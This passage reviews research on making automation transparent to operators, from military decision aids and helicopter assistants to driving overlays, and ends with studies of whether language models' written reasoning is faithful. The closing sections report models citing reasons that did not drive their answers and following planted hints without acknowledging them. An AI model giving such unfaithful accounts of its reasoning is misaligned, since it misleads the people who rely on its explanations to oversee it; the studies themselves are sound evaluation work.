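With enough assumptions, any story can be made to fit any evidence, so a complete column does not prove that the story is true. Counting the assumptions does not help much, because one assumption may be far less likely than three others together. With a fixed list of conclusions, there is also no column for a pilot who only means to harass the ship.

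A more basic problem is that both columns rely on the same data, so if the aircraft is really climbing, "descending towards the ship" is false in either column. Officers who tried early versions wanted to see the raw data before a decision to fire, and the designers let them call it up for any contact. In a later version, the designers also changed the alert list to show each alert's age instead of the time it occurred, so that officers didn't have to calculate the age themselves.

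### What eight Navy teams did with it

Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the aid with eight experienced teams in a simulated combat centre. Each team went through four crowded peacekeeping scenarios, two with only its usual displays and two with the aid added.

Observers checked once a minute whether the officers were attending to the aid, and they were in 66% of the checks. At set times, the experimenters asked each team which contacts mattered most and compared the answers with those of five independent experts. With the aid, teams named significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. Late in the scenario there was no difference, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft were obvious by then. Teams with the aid were also significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats.

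The aid did not change how many aircraft the teams warned or illuminated with radar. Some of the experts thought this count was a poor measure, because both actions are provocative and a commander who understands the situation well may rightly hold back.

The teams also talked less, exchanging sensor data less often and making significantly fewer remarks to clear up confusion about the situation. The kinds of questions they asked suggest that the display was the reason. They asked less often about speed, height and electronic signals, which the aid showed. They asked as often as before about where a track was on the map or how it had responded to a warning, which the aid did not show.

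Hutchins and colleagues report an incident like the anaesthetists' exchange, but without a spoken explanation. A commanding officer heard his tactical action officer order a warning, looked at the plot of the aircraft's path and immediately saw why, because the display had become part of their common ground.

The amount of discussion about an aircraft's intent did not change. The designers had wondered whether teams would spend more time on it once they no longer had to pass data around.

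These results are encouraging for the aid as a whole, but they provide little evidence about the basis for assessment. The experimenters could not test the panels separately, and the officers mostly used the quick panels in the upper half. The officers said that the basis for assessment helped substantially when data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft, but the study did not measure mistaken attacks. It also did not measure what officers did when the aid's assessment was wrong, which is the case that matters most for calibrated reliance. The data came straight from the simulator, so the study did not cover faulty sensors.

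Officers gave the aid 5.97 out of 7 for usefulness, but they did not like one of its panels or use it as intended, and the designers dropped it. The panel used coloured squares to show how well an aircraft matched the profile of a known threat, which supported the matching that officers do most of the time.

### The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate

The TADMUS aid assessed other people's aircraft, but the US Army's Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, an $80 million research project of the 1990s, also assessed its own crew. It was designed for a future two-pilot attack and scout helicopter, and it had to work out what the pilots were doing because one of its jobs was to choose what appeared on their screens.

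Miller and Hannen (1999) explain in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface* that the associate kept two models. The context model held the associate's assessment of the aircraft and the world. The task network held the tasks the crew could carry out in the helicopter and the alternative ways of doing each, and was adapted to the mission plan before take-off. Each task had conditions for starting and finishing. When an event in the context model or a pilot's action met one of these conditions, the associate marked the task as active or complete.

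If the sensors detect an enemy vehicle while the crew are flying towards their objective, a task called "actions on contact" starts automatically. It covers evading, scanning and reporting the threat.

Sensors miss some threats, though, such as rifle fire. The associate therefore also compared the pilots' behaviour with stored templates. If the pilots began evasive manoeuvres, swung a weapon round and started talking on the radio, it could infer that they were responding to a threat that no sensor had registered.

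The inference changed what the crew saw on their displays. While they flew towards the objective, the map showed a wide area with the planned route. During actions on contact, the associate would generally zoom in on the threat, remove the route symbols and draw the range of the enemy's weapons. If the crew decided to attack, the associate might replace the copilot's flight page with a weapons page.

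So a wrong inference could take away information the pilots needed. For example, they may have seen a distant enemy position and plan to fly past it. If the associate wrongly concludes that they are responding to the position, it removes the route from the map while they are using it. Without an explanation, a pilot might suspect a fault in the map or the navigation system.

### Four buttons and an override

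The designers put four small illuminated buttons in the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons showed, in a few words each, the current mission phase and the most important task for the pilot, the copilot, and the associate. A pilot who disagreed could press a button and assert a different task.

In the example, the pilot would see "actions on contact" on the button, understand why the map had changed, and switch the associate back to the flight towards the objective. The display shows only the associate's conclusion, not the templates or how well the crew's behaviour matched them. That is enough here because the pilots know best what they are trying to do.

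Four crews tested the system in a full simulator in early 1998. Beforehand, the pilots received an average of about 11 hours of practice and 14 hours of classroom training each. Each crew flew four long missions, two with the associate and two without it, using the same advanced sensors and weapons throughout. The results come from questionnaires because the performance data had not yet been analyzed.

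- **Recognizing the task.** The pilots rated how often the associate started actions on contact when it should have. The average was 4.15 out of 5, where 4 meant "frequently".
- **False alarms.** They also rated how often it started the task when they meant to continue past a threat. The average was 2.40, between "seldom" and "now and then".
- **The buttons.** The pilots gave the four displays between 4.0 and 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. The one for the associate's own task came last.
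- **Workload.** On a standard questionnaire, average workload was 46 with the associate and 57 without it, a significant difference.

Pilots could turn off any of the screen-management functions, but all eight kept every function on. Miller and Hannen suggest that the buttons and the associate's predictable behaviour may have made the pilots more tolerant of its mistakes.

That is plausible, but the test can't confirm it, because no crew flew with the associate but without the buttons. The designers also had the system infer intentions for only one task. Telling "responding to a threat" from "flying past it" is already hard, and a system that had to choose among dozens of tasks might be wrong more often. Some pilots complained of too little training with the buttons. The experiments on expert system explanations also showed that good ratings are weak evidence of understanding.

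### What each display exposes and what it costs

The Navy's panel needed many lines of text and the Army's needed four short labels, mainly because a pilot already knows what the Army's system is trying to infer. He can compare "actions on contact" with his own intentions in a second and be certain whether it is right. Officers on a ship have no such access to the intentions of an approaching aircraft, so they can't check the word "threat" unless the system also shows its grounds. VM's timeline was closer to the helicopter's buttons, since a nurse could check it at the bedside.

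The helicopter's labels are much less helpful to pilots for spotting the associate's errors about the outside world. If a sensor misidentifies a farm truck as an enemy vehicle, the button will read "actions on contact" and the pilots, who believe the same sensor, will agree with it. An evidence panel might at least show that the identification depended on a single sensor.

Because reading takes attention, the Navy teams turned to the panels they could take in at a glance, and valued the list of evidence for when they had time to read it. The list suits an aircraft that is still ten minutes away, but at one minute operators probably can't use more than the pointer and bars.

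Four labels take almost no time to read, but a pilot still has to look at them, and airline pilots often miss mode changes on their screens. The helicopter crews had an advantage over the crew at Amsterdam because a change in the associate's inference usually changed the map too. It is hard to overlook a route suddenly disappearing from the map, and the crew can read the label to find out why it did.

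The designs also differ in whether the operator can correct the system's mistakes. A helicopter pilot could correct the associate with a button. The Navy officers could not overrule the tested aid's priorities or threat assessments, and they asked for a way to do so. Morrison and colleagues relate this to how officers think. Officers reach an intermediate conclusion, such as that an aircraft is a low priority, and interpret later information in light of it. An aid that keeps using a different conclusion becomes less and less helpful.

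An override is safer in the helicopter, however, because pilots are rarely wrong about what they are doing, whereas an officer can be wrong about an aircraft, as the officers on the Vincennes were. If an officer changes "non-threat" to "threat", the aid should accept the new assessment and keep listing the civil air corridor as evidence against it.

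## Experiments on what transparency changes

The tests of the Navy's decision aid and the Army's helicopter associate compared whole systems, so they could not show which panel or button made the difference. Other researchers have run narrower experiments that keep the automation the same and change only the information on the screen. They vary what they call transparency, the extent to which a display shows the operator what the system has detected, why it acts and what it predicts.

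Because "transparency" covers all three, the results are harder to interpret than they look. Operators may do better with a more transparent display because it gives the system's reasons, or because it also gives them a useful fact about the situation. If the system never makes a mistake during the experiment, researchers can't tell whether operators would have noticed one.

### The three levels of the model

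The best-known framework for these experiments comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) divides the information an agent can show its operator into three levels. An agent here is a robot or program that makes plans and pursues goals.

- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions.
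- Level 2 is why: its reasoning, and the constraints it takes into account, such as terrain or fuel.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain these predictions are.

In a control station for unmanned vehicles, a dashed line on the map could show a proposed route (level 1). The size of each vehicle's icon could show how soon the vehicle would reach the target, and a faded icon could mean that the vehicle lacks the right equipment. The operator would then see at a glance why the agent did not choose the nearest vehicle (level 2). An estimated chance of success would belong to level 3.

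Chen and colleagues number their levels after Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, but their levels describe what is on the screen rather than what a person knows. Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, whereas a designer can leave out any of the display levels. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome, without the reasons.

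It is less clear where the system's own perception belongs. Endsley's level 1 is perceiving the things around you. In the 2014 model, level 1 is about the agent itself, and the definition does not list what the agent perceives around it. In one example, a robot that has to cross an area lacks information about where it could shelter from enemy fire, and telling the operator about this gap falls under level 2. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later display for the same robot that puts the robot's picture of its surroundings at level 1 and adds its uncertainty about that picture to level 3.

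The storage tank display would be scattered across the levels in the same way, with "Level 95%" at level 1, a note that the program has not checked sensor B at level 2, and any doubt about the reading at level 3. So a report that "level 2 transparency" helped people does not show whether they benefited from seeing more of the rules, *g*, or more of the estimate, *ŝ*.

Chen and colleagues also predicted that transparency would increase workload, because there is more to read, although well-integrated graphics might offset this. They thought people should trust a system less if its display reveals that it is unreliable, so transparency would not always increase trust.

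### Choosing between two plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent offered a top recommendation and a second plan. Each participant did eight missions with only the basic plans, eight with the agent's reasoning added, and eight with its projections and their uncertainty added as well.

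The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. Participants did better as the display became more transparent, and they were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when it showed all three levels. Neither workload nor response time increased.

The experiment is stronger for including an agent that made mistakes, but they were the kind that displaying the agent's reasoning can help expose. The agent went wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, so its estimate *ŝ* was incomplete but not necessarily false. Suppose the commander wants the vehicles to stay hidden, and the display shows that the agent has ranked the plans by speed alone. A participant who knows the commander's wishes can see what is missing. If the agent had instead placed a vehicle on the wrong side of a river, its reasons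 would have followed logically from the false position, and reading them might have made a bad plan look better.

Stowers and colleagues repeated the experiment with a slightly different screen and separated uncertainty from the other projections. People again performed best when the screen showed everything, but this time they took significantly longer to respond when there was more to read.

In both experiments, each successive display kept everything in the previous one and added more information. Neither experiment tested projections without reasons, the combination Chen and colleagues suggest for urgent decisions. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that neither experiment reported a measure of situation awareness. Participants chose better plans, but the experiments don't show whether they understood the situation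 better.

### A robot that always showed what it perceived

Selkowitz and colleagues did measure awareness. Their participants watched a simulated landscape for threats while keeping track of a robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Everybody used four versions of the robot's display:

1. The basic version showed the robot's location, goal and resources, and what it perceived of its surroundings and of the squad.
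2. Another added the main motive behind its current action, such as saving time.
3. A fuller one also had its predictions, including when it would arrive and what resources it would use.
4. The fullest marked its uncertainty with halos around the icons.

With the predictions on screen, participants gave better answers about what the robot would do next. They also gave better answers about why it was acting as it was than when they saw only its motive. Perhaps a forecast of a late arrival makes it easier to see why a robot is hurrying. Each effect accounted for only about 6% of the variation in scores. The halos brought no further benefit, whereas performance in Stowers and colleagues' experiment was best when uncertainty information was shown.

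Participants' knowledge of the basic facts did not differ between the four versions. This is unsurprising, because all four included the robot's situation model, its picture of its surroundings. The experiment varied only the reasons, predictions and uncertainty shown, so it can't measure how much the situation model helps.

The versions also do not separate the levels cleanly. The basic one already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to be a reason. Skraaning and colleagues find similar problems throughout the research on the model. Designers working from the same three levels put different content on the screen, sometimes within a single display, and the experiments lack a control condition with no transparency. They also consider the results for awareness sparse and weak, and those for performance and trust stronger but inconsistent. They conclude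 that it would be premature to accept the model as validated. That seems right, though their conclusion concerns the three levels as a guide to design. Particular pieces of information could still help people, and it is more useful to ask which ones do.

### Showing how good the data are

A few experiments have varied something closer to the quality of *ŝ*. Chen and colleagues describe one by Rovira and colleagues, in which participants scheduled vehicles with an automated aid that relied on information about travel times, weather, threats and target coverage. The display coloured each kind of information green, yellow or red according to its reliability, which depended partly on sensor conditions and partly on the information's age. When the task was demanding, performance fell less among people who had the colours than among people who didn't.

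Helldin and colleagues showed operators the accuracy and uncertainty of the sensors behind an automated target classifier. The operators classified more targets correctly, but they decided more slowly and reported a heavier workload. These two experiments support showing the source and age of a reading more than they support explaining the system's reasons, because they changed what people knew about the data and did not change the rules.

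Wright and colleagues found that the wording still matters in an experiment with RoboLeader, an agent that helped participants guide a convoy of robotic vehicles and sometimes recommended a change of route. One group got only the recommendation, another also got a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third got the reason and a time, such as "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

"Dense Fog ahead" is a fact about the road, though Wright and colleagues call this a test of the agent's reasoning. The rule that convoys should avoid fog goes unstated because everybody knows it. In the first experiment, participants had information about their original route but not about the alternative. Those who got the reason chose routes better and were less inclined to follow RoboLeader uncritically. Adding the time removed the benefit, and participants did about as badly as those who got no reason.

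This result probably reflects an ambiguous label more than a problem with timestamps. The time was meant to show when RoboLeader had received the information, but "1 hour" could equally mean that the fog was an hour's drive away or would last an hour. The tank display also gave an age, but its wording, "Unchanged for 3 hours", is less ambiguous, so the result is probably weaker evidence against it.

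In the second experiment, participants received information about both routes. Giving them reasons had no general benefit, perhaps because they could already compare the routes themselves. The reasons seemed to worsen performance among participants who had described themselves as prone to complacency.

The first RoboLeader experiment also shows that trust can be a misleading measure of success. Participants who were given no reason or the confusing time reported more trust but performed worse.

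### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Many participants in these experiments were students working with imaginary vehicles. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator.

Two of the experiments dealt with automation attached to individual parts of the plant, including controllers, protection systems and interlocks, which block an action until it is safe. These devices can confuse a crew, for example when an operator tries to start a pump and can't because of an interlock that isn't shown on the screen. Crews performed better when the displays made this automation visible.

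The benefit did not appear in the third experiment, where the automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays represented it as an agent. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore advise caution about extending the principle from small automatic devices to agents, the subject of most of the other experiments.

The difference may come from where the information appears as well as from the type of automation. A mark beside a pump puts the information where the operator is already looking, but a separate agent display is one more place to look. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024) found a similar pattern when they reviewed 17 controlled experiments in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. Transparency tended to help overall, but its effects on awareness, workload and performance varied with the task, the type of agent and how far designers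 had built the information into the main display.

The nuclear experiments varied how visible the automation's activity was, so they address hidden influence, where a device does something the crew can't see. The problem at Amsterdam was different, because the crew could see the word RETARD but did not realize that it was based on a false height reading.

### Four layers for a ship

Work on autonomous ships has come closest to separating rules from perception. In *Towards an approach to define transparency requirements for maritime collision avoidance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2023) divide a collision-avoidance system's information into four layers: what it has perceived, its internal reasoning, its decisions and its planned actions. They based the layers on the functions listed by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, so *ŝ* has its own layer.

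Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, describes observing and interviewing 11 navigators to find out what they need to know, then developing the displays in workshops with five. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues report the resulting experiment, in which 34 navigators interpreted the system's output in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. Four versions of the display differed in how much they revealed about the system's decisions, plans, reasoning and input data.

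Navigators understood more with the more transparent displays, and their workload did not rise. Complex traffic generally worsened all the measures, but transparency cancelled its effect on one of them, navigators' understanding of the system's reasoning.

Navigators took longer to work out the system's decisions and planned actions when the display included its reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to be careful in time-critical applications.

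The navigators' task was to understand the system, not to judge whether it was right. Suppose a system mistakes a fishing boat for a buoy and plans to pass close by it. A navigator who accurately reports what the system has identified and what it plans to do would get full marks for understanding its reasoning, but might still let the ship hit the boat. To catch the mistake, the navigator has to compare the system's picture with the radar or the view from the bridge.

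In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested transparency layers and found that they did not improve situation awareness at every level. Participants preferred the layers that helped them see what would happen next, but the researchers also noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making. Knowing what the system is about to do can make it easier for people to leave the decision to it.

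### Clutter, and the case for hiding things

Reported workload has risen less than Chen and colleagues feared. It did not rise in the experiments on choosing plans, the supply robot or the ships, although it did with Helldin's sensor information. Transparency has more consistently slowed decisions.

The objection that transparency clutters the display is harder to dismiss, because most experiments add only a few items to the screen and a real control room could add thousands. Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment in which transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. They accept that some automation should work unseen. For example, electronic stability control in cars corrects a skid by itself, and the driver gains nothing from seeing how it works.

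Their counterexample is the Boeing 737 MAX. Its engines sat further forward and higher than on older 737s, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too far. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor measured too steep an angle. The designers assumed pilots would never have to intervene, and the crew manual did not mention MCAS. On Lion Air flight 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019, a faulty sensor gave a false angle, MCAS kept pushing the nose down, and both aircraft crashed.

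Stability control and MCAS both make automatic corrections that the operator did not request. Skraaning and colleagues raise the possibility that MCAS would have been safe to hide if it had compared several sensors. Whether automation is safe to hide therefore depends largely on how likely its estimate is to be wrong and whether the system can detect the error itself. Skraaning and colleagues recommend testing such choices in realistic conditions with operators at the controls.

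Another way to reduce clutter is to adapt the display to changing conditions. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 publications on autonomous ships from 2015 to March 2025. That total overstates the evidence about displays because it includes work on regulation, safety validation and remote control centres. They found that unsafe actions by human controllers cluster around handovers and emergencies. They propose a display that estimates the operator's state and uses it to choose what to explain and when.

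This could spare a busy operator some reading. It also adds another estimate that may be wrong, much as the Army's helicopter associate could wrongly infer what its pilots were doing. A display that adds detail only when the system detects trouble would stay sparse during a failure the system doesn't detect, when the operator most needs the detail.

### Silent failures on the road

In many cars, the automation can steer and brake but the driver has to keep watching the road. If the car detects a situation it can't handle, it signals the driver to take over, but in a silent failure it gives no signal. In one earlier experiment that Wang and colleagues summarize, distracted drivers reacted more slowly and left their lane more often when lane-keeping failed silently. In another, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when they had been driving themselves.

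Wang and colleagues' own experiment, from April 2026, put 48 drivers in a moving simulator. It is unusually relevant here because it varied the display of the perceived situation separately from the display of the plan, and the car was wrong in every event they measured. They projected one of four overlays onto the driver's view of the road:

- Some drivers had no overlay.
- Some saw coloured boxes with labels around the things the car had detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, yellow for signs and traffic lights.
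- Some saw a green line for the car's path over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping distance.
- Some saw both the boxes and the line.

In the notation used for the tank, the boxes are *ŝ* and the line is *g*(*ŝ*), the action that follows from *ŝ*. None of the overlays showed a rule or a reason.

If the car failed to detect a pedestrian, there was no box around him, or the green line ran straight through the place where he was walking. There was no alarm, so the driver had to notice that the overlay did not match the road. This was easier than it would be in most control rooms because the overlay lay directly over the road.

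Each driver faced six failures on one drive. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a construction zone or a pedestrian crossing against a red light. The other three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked car. Half the drivers drove by day and half by night. Turning the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of the way counted as a takeover. After each failure, drivers rated their awareness of the situation, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt.

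Drivers usually took over successfully, with about 1.1 seconds to spare on average. Wang and colleagues list 186 successful takeovers and 32 events in which nobody took over. That makes 218 events, although 48 drivers with six events each would make 288.

Drivers who had only the boxes reported the most awareness. They rated it 0.61 points higher than drivers with no overlay and 0.45 points higher than drivers who had both the boxes and the line. The average rating was 5.2 out of 7. This result, at least, is some direct evidence of clutter, because adding the plan to the boxes made drivers feel less aware.

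The effect on takeovers is less certain. Wang and colleagues used a path analysis, which splits an overlay's effect into an indirect part, which works through awareness, and a direct part, which does not. In their model, the boxes raised awareness by 0.84, and each point of awareness raised the takeover score by 0.51. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of about 0.43. The model estimates the direct effect separately, and adding it to the indirect effect gives a rough overall effect.

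| Overlay, compared with none | Effect through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Planned path | 0.33 | −0.34 | −0.01 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

All three indirect effects are statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the overlays helped by making drivers more aware. None of the direct effects is significant, and each is very imprecise. For the planned path, the direct and indirect estimates cancel out. The table therefore provides some evidence that the boxes helped drivers intervene, but almost none that the path line did.

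Even for the boxes, the ratings may not show that awareness led drivers to take over, because drivers gave them after the event, when they knew how it had turned out. Somebody who has just braked in time for a pedestrian is probably more likely to remember being alert than somebody who has just hit one. Taking over could therefore have raised the awareness ratings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect the ratings. They also tested only 12 drivers with each overlay, and calculated that the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the overlay.

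Road conditions had a much clearer effect. The odds of a successful takeover were about nine times as high when the hazard was in plain view as when it was initially hidden, and about 15 times as high by day as by night. The boxes are of limited use with hidden hazards because a pedestrian behind a parked car has no box whether or not the system is working, so there is no discrepancy to notice until he steps out.

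According to the tables, drivers rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night, but Wang and colleagues write in their discussion that it was higher. They call this a "night-time vigilance effect" and use it to argue for displays that adapt to conditions, an argument the figures do not support.

### Trust in a car that has just failed

Showing the planned path had a strong effect only on trust. Drivers who saw the path line rated their trust in the car about 16 points higher than drivers with no overlay, and those who saw both the line and the boxes rated it about 21 points higher. Ratings averaged 46 and ranged from 0 to 91. The boxes alone did not raise trust significantly.

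Wang and colleagues treat this as a reason to show the plan, and recommend that designers balance trust against information overload. But all these ratings came just after the car had failed to deal with a hazard. Under Chen and colleagues' model, drivers would trust such a car less once they could see what was wrong with it.

In their defence, the drivers may have trusted the car and its display together, reasoning that the car makes mistakes but the green line reveals them in time. Researchers have offered a similar explanation for why people sometimes trust an unreliable agent more when it discloses its uncertainty. The disclosure makes the agent seem able to detect when it may be wrong. This explanation fits Mercado and colleagues' experiment, in which trust rose and people also got better at rejecting bad plans. It fits the cars less well, because a car in a silent failure does not detect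 that it is failing, and the green line looks equally smooth whether or not the car has detected the pedestrian in its path.

The experiment does not show that the extra trust did any harm. It couldn't show much about complacency, because drivers had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then encountered six more in a single drive. Someone who has commuted for a year without a silent failure would probably watch the overlay less closely.

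The boxes had the better pattern of results for a display meant to expose misperception, with more awareness and no significant rise in trust. Wang and colleagues classed any takeover outside the failures as an error, but their main analysis leaves these errors out and compares the overlays only on successful takeovers and time to spare. A driver who braked for every object without a box, including harmless ones such as lampposts, would have done very well on both measures.

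## Learned models and language models without a readable rule base

MYCIN could print Rule 009 because its programmers had written it, but a neural network has no written rules to print. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match its training examples. A physician or pilot could not interpret a printout of these weights.

Learned models often lack an explicit situation model as well. The tank program stored the entry "level = 95%". A network trained on sensor readings and past valve movements can map the observations *o* directly to an action. Some of its internal numbers may well track the level, but none is labelled "level", so a display can't simply show *ŝ*.

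Learned models and language models have no readable rule base, so designers give operators something else to judge them by, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered, a set of named intermediate outputs, or an account the model writes in ordinary language.

### Feature attributions and heat maps

In 2020 the Swedish public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a new jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends support accordingly. Berman (2026) reports in *What do you base that conclusion on?* that caseworkers saw ten factors that had influenced each assessment, such as the person's city and length of unemployment, but not how each factor had counted. One caseworker complained of sometimes not understanding "what tilts the scale".

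That list is a simple form of feature attribution, which assigns credit for an output to the inputs. Fuller versions give each input a signed number. A common method, SHAP, adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the prediction.

Suppose a network estimates the probability that the tank's inlet should close. Sensor A is stuck at 95% and sensor B correctly reads 60%. The estimate is 0.20 with neither reading, 0.80 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone and 0.74 with both. Adding A raises the estimate by 0.60 if A comes first and by 0.64 if A comes second, so A's share is the average, +0.62. The same calculation gives B a share of −0.08. The two shares add up to 0.54, the difference between the estimate with neither reading and the estimate with both.

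This helps the operator decide which instrument to check first. But the shares depend only on the network and the two readings, so they would be the same if A were right and B were the broken sensor. The operator still needs to see the readings and how old they are.

Attributions also don't show how the network interpreted an input. For a patient on a ventilator, a network could yield "expired carbon dioxide: +0.4" whether or not it had identified the stage of treatment correctly. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, make the general point that these methods highlight influential features without revealing the associations a model has learned, which can create an illusion of human-like reasoning.

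A heat map does the same for images by colouring the areas that most affected the output. If a harbour camera shows a buoy carrying a diver's flag, a bright patch over the flag indicates that the flag affected the output. The patch could look the same whether the network classified the buoy as a warning of people in the water or as an ordinary channel marker.

Berman proposes starting from a simpler kind of model, in which each factor has a fixed weight, and generating short verbal arguments from the weights. Orthopaedic surgeons who tried this in a design workshop on spinal surgery found the explanations informative and could interpret them correctly. For a decision that depends on a table of patient facts, this may well be better than explaining a neural network afterwards. It seems unlikely to work for a harbour camera, where the inputs are pixels.

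### Concept bottleneck models

A designer can also build the network so that it has to produce a readable situation model. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first turns the raw input into scores for a fixed list of concepts that people have named, and the second calculates the result from those scores alone:

*o* → *ĉ* → *h*(*ĉ*)

Here *ĉ* is the list of scores and *h* is the second stage. The concepts for the harbour camera might be "diver's flag", "person in the water", "fire" and "keep-out sign". If the display reads "diver's flag: 0.05" and the operator can see the flag, the operator knows that the model has missed it. Unlike a heat map, the scores can be corrected. If the operator sets this one to 1, the second stage recalculates its advice.

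The correction works only because the advice must be computed from the scores. Detected objects, like the boxes that Wang and colleagues projected onto the road, are intermediate outputs too, but a car might plan its path directly from the camera image while a separate detector draws the boxes. Drivers would then see what the detector found, which might differ from what the plan relied on.

Concept bottlenecks require somebody to choose the concepts and label training examples with them. The resulting explanations cannot show a hazard that is not one of those concepts.

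If the second stage receives fractional scores instead of yes-or-no values, those scores can come to encode other information during training. A fire score of 0.12 may then affect the advice for reasons unrelated to fire, and an operator who corrects it to zero may change the advice in unexpected ways.

### Written reasoning

A language model seems to offer the ideal display because it can explain in a few plain sentences what is happening, what it means and what to do. Many models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

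Unlike a rule printed by MYCIN, a language model's explanation is more output from the network, and the design does not guarantee that it describes how the network reached its answer. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's underlying reasoning process. An explanation can be plausible, fluent and persuasive without being faithful.

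Faithfulness is also separate from truth. Suppose a language model advising on the tank outputs, "Level 60%. Close the inlet as a precaution." The operator looks into the tank, finds it a little over half full and trusts the advice. If the advice was really based on sensor A's reading of 95%, the operator has checked a true statement that had no bearing on the advice. A false but faithful explanation, such as "Level 95%, from sensor A", would be much more helpful because the operator could see which reading to dispute.

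Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the input and checking whether the answer changes as the explanation implies, because nobody can judge faithfulness by reading the explanation.

### Tests that remove the stated reasons

If a model cites a finding as a reason for its diagnosis, removing that finding from the case should affect the diagnosis. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested this with six models and 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. Each model answered and cited about five clinical concepts. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when removed.

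In a worked example, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. GPT-4o-mini answered that tests would show low parathyroid hormone, a result of DiGeorge syndrome. Removing the heart defect from the case description changed the answer, but removing the jaw and palate findings did not, although the model had cited them.

Correct answers scored 21% on this test, and incorrect ones 40%. Bolla and colleagues conclude that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut and cite plausible reasons afterwards. The difference may also have simpler explanations. An easy case may contain several findings that each suffice for the diagnosis, so removing one would not change the answer even if the model used them all. Uncertain answers, which are often wrong, will also sometimes change by chance after a removal, which would raise their score. The score does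 not correct for this. In a separate test on the same newborn, GPT-4o-mini changed its answer when the researchers only reworded the question.

Two models typically gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 9% of their cited concepts. A single model asked the same question repeatedly shared only 3% to 14% of its concepts across its answers, so the low overlap between models shows mainly that the lists are unstable, not that the models agree for different reasons. This instability is still a problem for operators, because someone who asked twice could get two quite different justifications for the same advice.

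Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on three leading models of 2025, ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 questions from the same source. For each reasoning step, the models had to quote the words in the question that the step relied on. Blanking out those words changed the answer for only about 10% of steps.

They add that removals corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, and treat this as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. This is weak evidence because ChatGPT's correction rate is based on only the eight questions it first got wrong, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

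*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit models' explanations of their own decisions. One reason is that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so the test may not measure the decision the model would otherwise have made. The low percentages are better read as a warning against assuming that a cited reason was necessary than as a measure of how often models give false reasons.

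### Tests that plant a hint

Another test avoids the problem of redundant evidence by adding a known influence. Researchers ask the model a question, then ask it again with a hint towards a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint almost certainly influenced the change, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to multiple-choice questions for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. When the hint was wrong, the models chose the hinted option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint. Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases, though Claude followed wrong hints about as often as the other two.

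In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a much larger version with 12 models whose weights are public, 498 questions and six kinds of hint. One hint attributed the wrong answer to a Stanford professor, and another attributed it to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Young counted only the 10,276 cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

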